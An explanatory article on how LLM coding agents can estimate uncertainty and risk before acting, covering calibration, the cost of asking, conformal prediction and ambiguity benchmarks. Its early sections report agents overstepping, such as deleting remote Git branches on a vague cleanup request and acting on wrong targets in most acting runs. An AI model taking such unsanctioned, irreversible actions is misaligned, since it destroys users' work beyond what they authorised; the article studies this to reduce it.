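# Uncertainty and Risk Estimates for Choosing an LLM Coding Agent's Next Action

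## What a coding agent must estimate before it acts

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are widely used examples. Before each step, the agent can act, run a test, ask the user, revise its plan or stop. Uncertainty estimation informs that choice, mainly by estimating the probability that an action is right and the harm it would do if wrong. The theory comes from weather forecasting, pattern recognition and decision analysis, and most of it is decades older than language models. It has been applied to agents only recently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers and found almost no work on agents before 2024.

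In a coding agent's loop, the model proposes a command, a program around it (the harness) runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and proposes the next command. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a chain of actions, observations and environment states. It divides the state into the log of the interaction so far, which the model sees in full, and the real condition of the system, which the model sees only through its tools. The model can't see much of what matters to a decision until it runs a command that reveals it.

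Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", an example adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of changes to the code. Some branches exist only on one developer's machine (local branches), and others are on a server the whole team shares (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its safety check to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

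### Three unknowns in one request

Three separate things were unknown when the agent issued the delete command.

Before a coding agent acts on a request to clean up old branches, it must estimate what the user means, whether the planned action will work, and how much harm a mistake would do. "Clean up" could mean delete or list for review, and "old" could mean already merged into the main code or untouched for a year. Once the agent has settled on an interpretation, the action will work only if the pattern matches the intended branches and no others, and the server accepts the command. Deleting a local branch whose changes are already in the main code does almost no harm, but a colleague's unfinished work may take weeks to redo if the agent deletes the only copy.

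A delete command can run without error and still remove things the user wanted to keep. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classes this as a problem of authorization, since the agent is capable of the task but does unsanctioned damage while completing it. Harm also varies independently of what the user asked for. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports grading flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 for severity, and overwriting a scratch file rates a 0.

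A single confidence number doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent may report low confidence because the action is hard or because the request is vague, and that these cases call for different responses. Matsnev therefore prompts the model to write down a "request uncertainty" before choosing an action: 0 if the goal allows one reading, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model reports its confidence in the action separately. When request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

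Matsnev tried this on simulated shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. On the household tasks, the F1 score for asking, averaged over five models, was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. This score combines the share of vague requests the model asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted. The gain was uneven, though. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague household requests but only about one in ten of the vague shopping requests. On the household tasks, 94% of its questions were warranted. The extra bookkeeping also lowered average task success across all the benchmarks from 28.6% to 27.0%.

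The best evidence for coding work comes from *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings vary how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it names the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The software environment and the one correct action stay the same across a task's wordings, and a script compares the system before and after each run.

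When the target was fully named, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted ended safely, with the right thing done and nothing else touched. When the target fitted several candidates, as "the old one" might, only 8.6% did. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent overstepped, by acting on a wrong object or doing more than necessary, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and all ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so these rates are a poor guide to a current frontier model under supervision. The greater harm from a vague target seems more likely to last than the rates themselves. A request like "clean up old branches" carries this risk because it mainly leaves out which branches it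 means.

### When to ask and when to look

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself, which in the textbook account more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, which more data can remove. Lin and colleagues use this distinction to choose actions, so that an agent asks the user when a request is ambiguous and retrieves information when a fact is missing. For example, an agent can run one Git command to check whether the branch `fix-login` is already part of the main code, so asking the user would waste their time. But it should ask whether the user meant remote branches, because the repository doesn't contain the answer.

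Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, turn this into a calculation. A model proposes several readings of the user's goal (five, in their experiments) and gives, for each reading *k*, a probability distribution pₖ over possible next actions. Let m be the average of those distributions, and H the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then:

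H(m) = [H(m) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

The bracket measures how much the readings disagree about what to do next. If it is high, the agent asks. The last term is the doubt that remains inside each reading, and if that is high, the agent checks the system. Suppose the branch request has two readings, one of which leads with certainty to deleting local branches and the other to deleting remote ones. The bracket is then ln 2, about 0.69, and the last term is 0, so the agent should ask. If instead both readings leave an even choice between deleting `fix-login` and keeping it, the bracket is 0 and the last term is 0.69, so the agent should look. When both terms are high the agent asks first, because what it should look up depends on the answer. (Other methods keep a short list of plausible readings, called a prediction set, and ask when more than one is left.)

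Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. It raised the success rate from 17.4% for the bare agent to 28.2%. A version that replaced the entropies with a plain prompt telling a model to choose between asking, checking and acting reached 25.8%, so most of the gain came from having the choice rather than from the entropies. Of the 19,022 steps they classified by the kind of information at issue, 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned something on the user's side. The ratio for coding may differ, but a repository's files, history and tests surely offer at least as much to look up as an airline's booking system.

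Without help, models have done this sorting poorly. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave six models 650 questions that were ambiguous, lacked a necessary document or exceeded the model's ability. Each model had to choose between asking the user, retrieving documents and reasoning at greater length. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of those with a missing document, and it mostly attributed its difficulty to the user's wording. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

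*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the division between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty does not suit interactive agents. An agent can easily reduce the ambiguity in a vague request by asking, even though ambiguity is classed as aleatoric, and missing knowledge becomes irreducible if every search comes up empty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, had already warned that neither notion is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other.

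*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the definition from the other direction, arguing that some missing knowledge remains after any amount of the usual data but disappears with one sample from another source. The branch request is an example, since an agent could read the repository forever without learning what the user meant, but one reply would settle it. The terminology also conflicts, because the disagreement term that Li and colleagues call aleatoric is epistemic in the classical version, where the disagreement is between possible models rather than readings of a goal. A coding agent needs to know only whether the missing information is with the user or in the system.

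### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's probability estimates for its plans are more reliable if they are calibrated and if they discriminate between success and failure. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, claims made at 80% come true 80% of the time. They discriminate if they are higher for the cases that succeed than for the cases that fail. Estimates can have either property without the other.

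An agent has made ten deletions. It gave a confidence of 0.9 to five, four of which were right, and 0.6 to the other five, two of which were right.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.15.
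- **The Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The squares add up to 4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225. Lower is better.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a random success has a higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

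| Forecast for the same ten deletions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five (as stated) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten (the base rate) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Six of the ten deletions were right, so a forecaster who says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which branch to leave alone. ECE doesn't detect this problem, but the Brier score does, because it rewards separating good cases from bad ones as well as penalizing miscalibration. Starting from the base rate's 0.24, the agent's score falls by 0.04 because its stated confidences separate the cases and rises by 0.025 because they are too high, giving 0.225. According to Lin and colleagues, ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and a different choice can change which method looks best.

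Agents have scored poorly on both calibration and discrimination. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Oh and colleagues tested how well the stated confidence of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 predicted success in customer-service tasks. The AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Neither result comes from coding tasks, and newer versions of these models exist.

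*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with good calibration across many questions often struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This looks like the base-rate problem again. A score that only tracks task difficulty can be well calibrated over a hundred tasks and still not help an agent choose between two patches for one bug.

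### Repairing a miscalibrated score

Miscalibration is the easier defect to fix. Recalibration uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a function from raw scores to probabilities, as in the last row of the table.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier, fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters, a slope and a shift. It needs little data but assumes that the distortion has that shape. Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, and fits the best step function that meets this condition. It can correct distortions of many shapes, but with few cases it also fits the noise. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number,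 T, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no claim, the raw output is the log-odds, so a T of 2.7 turns a stated 0.95 into 0.75.

These recalibration methods add no information. For a yes-or-no score, temperature scaling and ordinary Platt scaling preserve the order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, while isotonic regression can change the order only by merging neighbouring scores into ties. If an agent's scores do not separate safe deletions from dangerous ones, the recalibrated scores will not either. Recalibration also applies only to the kind of prediction it was fitted on. For instance, multiplying calibrated confidences for single steps does not give a calibrated confidence for a long run.

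### The price of a question

Let p be the probability that an action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter, including the interruption and the wait. A right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and asking costs c for certain. Acting is better when (1 − p)L < c, which is to say when

p > 1 − c/L

If c is 5 minutes of somebody's time and a wrong deletion loses 10 minutes because someone has to restore a local branch, the threshold is 0.50. For a loss of 100 minutes, the threshold is 0.95. For 10,000 minutes, roughly a month of working days, it is 0.9995. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore enough to delete the local branch but far too low to delete the only copy of a month's work.

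In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine declines to classify a character when its probability of being right falls below a threshold set by the losses from errors and rejections. Ronald Howard described the general idea in 1966 as information value theory. The value of information is the expected loss of the best decision without it, minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. If the alternative is to act at once, a question that removes all uncertainty is worth (1 − p)L, so asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L exceeds c, which is the same threshold as before.

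Howard's version also covers tests, searches and dry runs, which give only partial answers. An agent can run them one after another, updating p each time. No such check is worth more than a perfect answer would be, so at p = 0.95 and L = 100, checking is worth at most 5. Information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision.

Existing agents do not follow a rule like this. When Ji and colleagues reworded an instruction so that the same operation fell on a shared or production system, the share of runs in which the agent acted only fell from 65.5% to 64.0%. Under the rule, such a jump in L is a strong reason to ask. Agents did ask more often when the target was vaguer. Ji and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a missing target suggests an obvious question ("which branch?"), while danger alone does not. Matsnev's fixed cut-off also ignores how much harm a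 mistake would do. If request uncertainty is treated as the probability of a misreading, a cut-off of 0.5 is optimal only when a mistake is exactly twice as bad as asking a question.

Under this rule, overconfidence does harm only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. Suppose that L is 100 and an agent states a probability slightly over 0.95 that its action is correct, when the true frequency is 0.75. The agent acts because it calculates an expected loss just under 5, which is the loss from asking, but the real expected loss is 25. The same overconfidence does no harm at L = 10, where acting is still the better choice at 0.75, or at L = 10,000, where the agent asks at either probability. With these probabilities, it does harm only when L is between 20 and 100.

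Discrimination matters just as much. In the example of the ten deletions, with c = 5 and L = 10, the stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 are both above 0.50, so the agent acts every time, makes four mistakes and loses 40. It also loses 40 with the base-rate forecast. With the recalibrated scores, the agent acts on the five cases at 0.8 and asks about the five at 0.4. It then loses 10 for one mistake and 25 for the questions, a total of 35.

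### Why rare disasters defeat the data

The discussion so far has treated all mistakes as equally harmful. In general, the expected loss is the probability of each possible mistake multiplied by its harm, summed over all of them. Suppose a deletion has a 4% chance of removing a branch that someone can restore, with a harm of 10, and a 0.1% chance of destroying work, with a harm of 10,000. The restorable mistake contributes 0.4 to the expected loss and the destroyed work contributes 10. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, even though the agent is right 95.9% of the time.

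An ordinary record of past performance can't establish that one-in-a-thousand figure. If the true disaster rate is q, the chance of n independent trials without a disaster is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn), which drops to 5% when qn is about 3. A clean record of n trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, disaster rates above about 3/n, but not lower ones. For L = 100, the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.05, and 60 clean trials are enough to show that the agent meets it. For L = 10,000, the highest acceptable rate is 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 clean trials, or about 9,500 trials if one of them fails.

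Available data sets are far too small to confirm a very low failure rate. The benchmark of Ji and colleagues has 2,208 prompts, and passing all of them would bound the failure rate at about 0.14%, even with the generous assumption that 32 wordings of the same task are independent. Anthropic's test set of real cases in which Claude Code overreached had only 52 entries, because each one required a dangerous attempt in a real session that somebody then caught and labelled. Records also become outdated, since an agent may fail at a different rate with a new model or in an unfamiliar repository.

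Calibration metrics don't reveal this problem. An agent that states a probability of 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.998 has a calibration error of about 0.002, which would normally be considered excellent. At L = 10,000, the agent's estimate implies an expected loss of 1 from acting, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking a question, but the true expected loss from acting is 20.

When the possible harm is that large, lowering L is usually easier than proving that p is high enough. Before deleting remote branches, an agent can save a copy of each under a backup name. A wrong deletion then takes ten minutes to repair instead of a month, so the threshold falls from 0.9995 to 0.50 and a rough estimate of p is enough. Where no backup is possible, the agent should ask, however confident it claims to be.

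## Classifying the task: label probabilities, prediction sets and a planner that asks for help

A coding agent first has to work out what kind of task it has received. Suppose a user writes, "Why do people get logged out after five minutes?" The user may want an explanation, a bug fix, or a longer timeout in a settings file. Four labels cover most requests of this kind: question only, bug fix, new feature and configuration change. The label determines whether the agent should edit any files.

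A language model can classify a request when the prompt includes the request, a definition of each label, and an instruction to reply with one label. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes how Microsoft used GPT-4.1-mini this way to label each request to its Copilot assistant with an intent from a two-level list. The prompt also included three other messages from the same conversation, because a message like "give me 10 more" is unclear without context.

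Since September 2026, companies have also sold models that only classify. The first, TypeSafe's Jev, returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared Jev with the specially built classifiers from 24 published papers. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, mostly those with plain labels. Where it did worse, the cause was most often a convention that the human annotators had followed but that wasn't clear from the label's name. For example, a classifier can't tell from the label "configuration change" that a software team files every timeout complaint under it.

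### Three ways to get label probabilities

The most direct method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, the unit of text it produces at each step. The prompt gives each label a letter and ends where the answer should begin. Some probability goes to tokens other than these letters, so the program divides each letter's probability by the letters' total. If A (question only) gets 0.589, B (bug fix) 0.2375, C (configuration change) 0.1235 and D (new feature) almost nothing, the total is 0.95 and the normalised probabilities are 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 and roughly 0. Letters are easier to score than full names. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that names such as `card_arrived` and `card_declined` share their first tokens, so scoring them takes several passes through the model.

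Adding up the label probabilities before normalising them can reveal a faulty prompt. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) read label probabilities from open models and got a total of 0.000 from OpenAI's gpt-oss, because their prompt stopped just before a formatting marker that the model would have written first. The normalised answers still looked plausible, so the fault would have been easy to miss without the total.

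A second method is to ask the model to write the probabilities, as in "question only 60%, bug fix 25%". This works with any model, even if its provider hides token probabilities. But the numbers are generated text, so they may not match how often the model would choose each label or how often it would be right. They tend to be too high, as Matsnev found with GPT-5.1.

The third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each label. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) scores exam answers this way. Twenty samples give probabilities in steps of 0.05 and take twenty times as much compute as one. A label that the model would choose 10% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of not appearing in any of them. Sampling has an advantage with models that reason before they answer. Such a model has usually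 settled on a label by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability reflects little of its earlier uncertainty. Each sample contains its own reasoning and can reach a different label.

### What distorts them

The order in which the labels are listed can change a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave eleven open models two tasks with 20 options each, and reversing the list changed the answer on 33% of the items. They correct for this by asking once for each rotation of the list, so that every label occupies every position, and averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a label's score is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ reflects how well label i fits and bⱼ is a bonus for being in position j. Over a full set of rotations, every label receives the same total bonus, which cancels when the program normalises the scores. The share of answers that changed under reversal fell to 14%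 on one task and 18% on the other, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points. The remaining changes show that the bias isn't purely additive. With four labels, the correction takes four short calls.

The wording of a label can override its definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, built a set of support tickets in which the decision to escalate depended only on the written definitions. One open classifier scored 74% when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89% when the same definitions were labelled A and B. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, improved from 79% to 91%. On everyday classification tasks, deleting the definitions made no measurable difference to the first model, and when a label contradicted its definition, accuracy fell to 14%. A developer who defines "configuration change" to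 exclude production settings may therefore find that the model classifies by the name alone. Azizi and colleagues suggest testing for this without labelled data by asking twice, changing only the names, and checking whether the probabilities move. They also warn against relying on a confidence threshold, because their models were more confident when wrong in cases where labels and definitions conflicted.

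Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can distort the probabilities too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on exam questions before post-training and 0.074 after. Providers rarely release the earlier version, so users usually work with the less calibrated one.

Dhar and colleagues measured the token probabilities of four newer models, with a few randomly chosen, correctly labeled examples in each prompt. The corrected figures come from a small network that adjusts the model's confidence in a new answer based on how the model did on those examples.

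| ECE | Intent classification, raw | Corrected | Whether to call a tool, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.212 | 0.049 | 0.364 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.172 | 0.041 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.107 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | not tested | 0.177 | 0.047 |

Choosing examples similar to the new request also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's raw error on intents from 0.107 to 0.071. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only commercial model of the four, because such tests are expensive and commercial providers expose few token probabilities. Jev isn't well calibrated without adjustment either. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, fitting a single temperature on 400 labelled items cut its error from 0.206 to 0.048.

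### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several actions remain

Even with a well-calibrated probability of 0.62, an agent still needs a rule for deciding whether to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, proposes one that works even when the probabilities are poor. The system is called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". In the paper's standard example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

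KnowNo has a language model write four different next actions, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave", and labels them A to D. It adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each letter. Scoring the written actions directly would work badly, because a long sentence gets a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. The robot acts if one option is left and asks the person to choose if there are several.

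The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. For example, a coding agent's threshold could be calculated from 99 past requests that someone has labeled correctly, with the requirement that the set omit the right label for at most 10% of new requests.

1. Run the classifier on each past request and compute 1 − p(true label). The result is large when the classifier gave the right label little probability.
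2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n requests and an error target α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as *SAFER* (2025) states it. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. If that value is 0.85, keep every label of a new request for which 1 − p is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

For the question about logouts, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The prediction set includes "question only" and "bug fix" but not "configuration change". Because it contains two labels, an agent following KnowNo's rule would ask for help.

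The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new request's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives its true label, which is still unknown. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the true label is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A bad classifier gives low probabilities to right labels, which lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set. More labels then enter, and the user has to answer more questions.

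Ren and colleagues saw this happen when they changed models. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B regardless of content. With a target of 85%, KnowNo still picked the right plan 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. With Google's PaLM 2, it picked the right plan equally often and asked for help in 67% of cases. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 also asked in 67% of cases and offered the person fewer options on average (1.86 against 2.22), so this kind of post-training did no harm here.

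Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a target. That rule is only sound if the probabilities are calibrated. In the kitchen trials, when the rule was tuned to pick the right plan as often as KnowNo did, the robot had to ask for help in 81% of cases, compared with 67% for KnowNo. A robot that never asked picked the right plan 62% of the time. Estimating probabilities by counting labels over 20 varied prompts worked well at some settings, but the right option sometimes never came up and so got a probability of zero. Asking the model to list the plausible options itself performed worst in simulation.

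The help rates are high because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. KnowNo chose correctly in 87% of the kitchen trials but completed the task in 76%, because the arm could fail to carry out a correct plan. Similarly, a coding agent can correctly recognize that the user wants a bug fix and still fail to fix the bug.

### Prediction sets for intents, tools and groups of models

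A year after KnowNo, *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) applied the same idea to customer requests, using the intents left in the prediction set to form a clarifying question. Šuppa and Kopčan reran that method with Jev, and on three data sets every prediction set contained every intent, so an agent using it would have asked for clarification on every request. On one of them, CLINC150, which has 150 possible intents, the main cause was rounding. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the true intent's probability was rounded to zero for 1.8% of the calibration requests. The method's error target was 1%, so the threshold had to fall to zero, which admits every intent, even though Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time. Microsoft's competing model doesn't round this way, and its prediction sets contained a single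 intent for 84.9% of the CLINC150 requests. Estimating probabilities from label counts over 20 samples can cause the same problem, since the counts are often exactly zero.

To reduce the number of questions put to the user, Ren and colleagues suggested optimising for sets with one member, since the planner has to ask whether a set has two members or four. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this. On exam questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the share of sets with more than one answer to 54%, from 78% under an established method. Both methods included the right answer 95% of the time. The average set size stayed about the same, so the new method made some sets larger while shrinking others to one answer.

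When a prediction set has several members, the agent can also ask the model to choose again from only that set. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) does this with sets of candidate tools built with a 95% target. This takes a second model call but no human time. It seems a sensible first step for a coding agent when the doubt comes from a long list of similar tools, but it can't determine what the user meant.

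*From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies the method to several models that debate a question and state a probability for each answer. The system averages these probabilities, acts if the conformal set contains one answer, and otherwise refers the case to a person. On eight subjects from a hard exam benchmark, 82% of the cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer had more than one answer in the set, so the system referred them. Acting whenever the models agreed would have let all of these errors through. The system was correct in 90% to 97% of the cases it acted on early, which the paper rightly attributes to selecting easier cases rather than to better reasoning.

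### When the label makes no difference

Under all these rules, the agent asks or looks again whenever more than one label remains. That is often the wrong condition for a coding agent to use, because two labels may call for the same action. Suppose the logouts come from one line in a settings file, so the edit is the same whether the user calls it a bug fix or a configuration change. The losses below are in minutes of the user's time, and a question still counts as 5 minutes.

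| What the user wanted | Answer | Edit | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Bug fix | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Configuration change | 10 | 0 | 5 |

An unwanted explanation wastes 10 minutes, because the user has to come back and request the change. An unwanted edit wastes 30 minutes, because someone must notice it, review it and undo it. The next table gives the expected loss of each action for three sets of probabilities.

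| Probabilities (question, bug, configuration) | Answer | Edit | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 3.8 | 18.6 | 5 | Answer |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.04, 0.50, 0.46 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 5 | Edit |

With a threshold of 0.15, more than one label remains in every row, so an agent following KnowNo's rule would ask in all three cases, although asking is worthwhile only in the second. In the first case, the remaining labels call for different actions, but explaining the timeout would do so little harm if it were the wrong choice that it is better than asking. In the third case, the two leading labels are the closest in probability, but both lead to the same edit, so the answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

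Unlike the prediction set, the table depends on the probabilities being accurate. If the 0.62 in the first case is unreliable, a cautious agent could compare actions only by their worst loss among the remaining labels. The worst loss is 10 for answering, 30 for editing and 5 for asking, so the agent would ask. An agent can also combine the two methods by using the conformal set to remove implausible labels, then asking only if the best action differs among the labels that are left.

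However, the set must not remove a label just because it is improbable. Suppose the label at 0.13 meant that the user wanted the production server left alone, and that an edit would then lose 10,000 minutes. That label alone would add 1,300 minutes to the expected loss of editing, yet a threshold of 0.15 would drop it. Conformal prediction limits how often the right label is missing but ignores the size of the resulting loss. Labels that forbid a dangerous action should therefore stay in the table at any probability.

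Vendors have started to describe their products' behaviour in similar terms. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions "when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, the model can also keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the reply. Waiting for an answer therefore delays less of the work, which justifies asking more questions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all requests. If four in five requests are plain questions and the set contains the right label for 97% of them, it can miss the right label for 38% of the other requests and still average 90%. Those other requests may be the ones for changes, where mistakes do the most harm. A developer can calibrate each label separately, but this needs enough past examples of the rarest label.

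The average also combines requests on which the agent asks with those on which it acts. A miss does little harm when the set has several members, because the user can reply that none of the options is right, but when the set has only one member, the agent acts without asking. If half of all sets have one member and every miss falls among them, the agent is wrong on 20% of the requests it handles without asking, even though the guarantee holds exactly.

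The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 past requests in the set, the true coverage is typically within about 3 points of 90%, and sometimes lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half. Stricter targets need more data, and for an error rate of one in a thousand the formula requires at least 999 labelled requests. With fewer, it keeps every label.

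A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble those used for calibration. A threshold fitted on one team's requests carries no guarantee for another team, and a new model version needs a new calibration. The label list must also allow for requests that fit none of the named labels. KnowNo's option E covers actions that the model failed to think of, and a request classifier needs an "other" label for the same reason. Some requests need two labels, as when a user wants both an explanation and a fix. When several options are acceptable, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whichever acceptable option the model rates highest.

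The situations a coding agent meets are not independent draws from a fixed source, because what it sees at step ten depends on the files it opened and the edits it made in the first nine. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that applying the method one step at a time gives no guarantee for the whole run.

Ren and colleagues partly solve this by calibrating on whole runs. They score each past run by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step, and derive one threshold from those scores. If a new run resembles the old ones, the correct action has a known chance of being in the prediction set at every step. This guarantee also requires the person to always answer correctly, because a wrong answer could lead the robot into situations that the calibration runs did not contain.

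Longer runs require more requests for help, because one hard step is enough to give the whole run a low score. When a robot had to sort only three toy food items, KnowNo made every choice correctly in 76% of runs, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. A coding task can take hundreds of steps, and the threshold would probably fall so low that the agent would ask for help at nearly every step. Prediction sets suit the opening request much better, because it arrives before the agent has changed anything and a team can collect hundreds of past examples for calibration.

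## Recognising an underspecified request: Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench

A coding agent that has correctly labelled a request as a bug fix may still not know enough to fix the bug. A request is underspecified if it leaves out something the correct change depends on, such as the error message or the behaviour the user expects. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that in 56% of them the opening instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. The agent therefore has to judge both whether something is missing and whether only the user can supply it.

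### Ambig-SWE: bug reports with the details removed

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test now called Ambig-SWE. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had checked these issues for clarity. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out the details an agent would need to solve it.

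Agents then worked on the issues under three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent got the original issue. In the Hidden condition, it got only the summary and had nobody to ask. In the Interaction condition, it got the summary and could question a simulated user up to three times. GPT-4o played this user and had access to the full issue, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change.

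The prompt in the Interaction condition tells the agent that details are missing and that it must ask about them, so this condition measures how well a model uses answers but not whether it would have noticed they were missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues test detection separately by giving the agent either version of an issue and recording whether it asks. Another test measures how much new information the answers contain.

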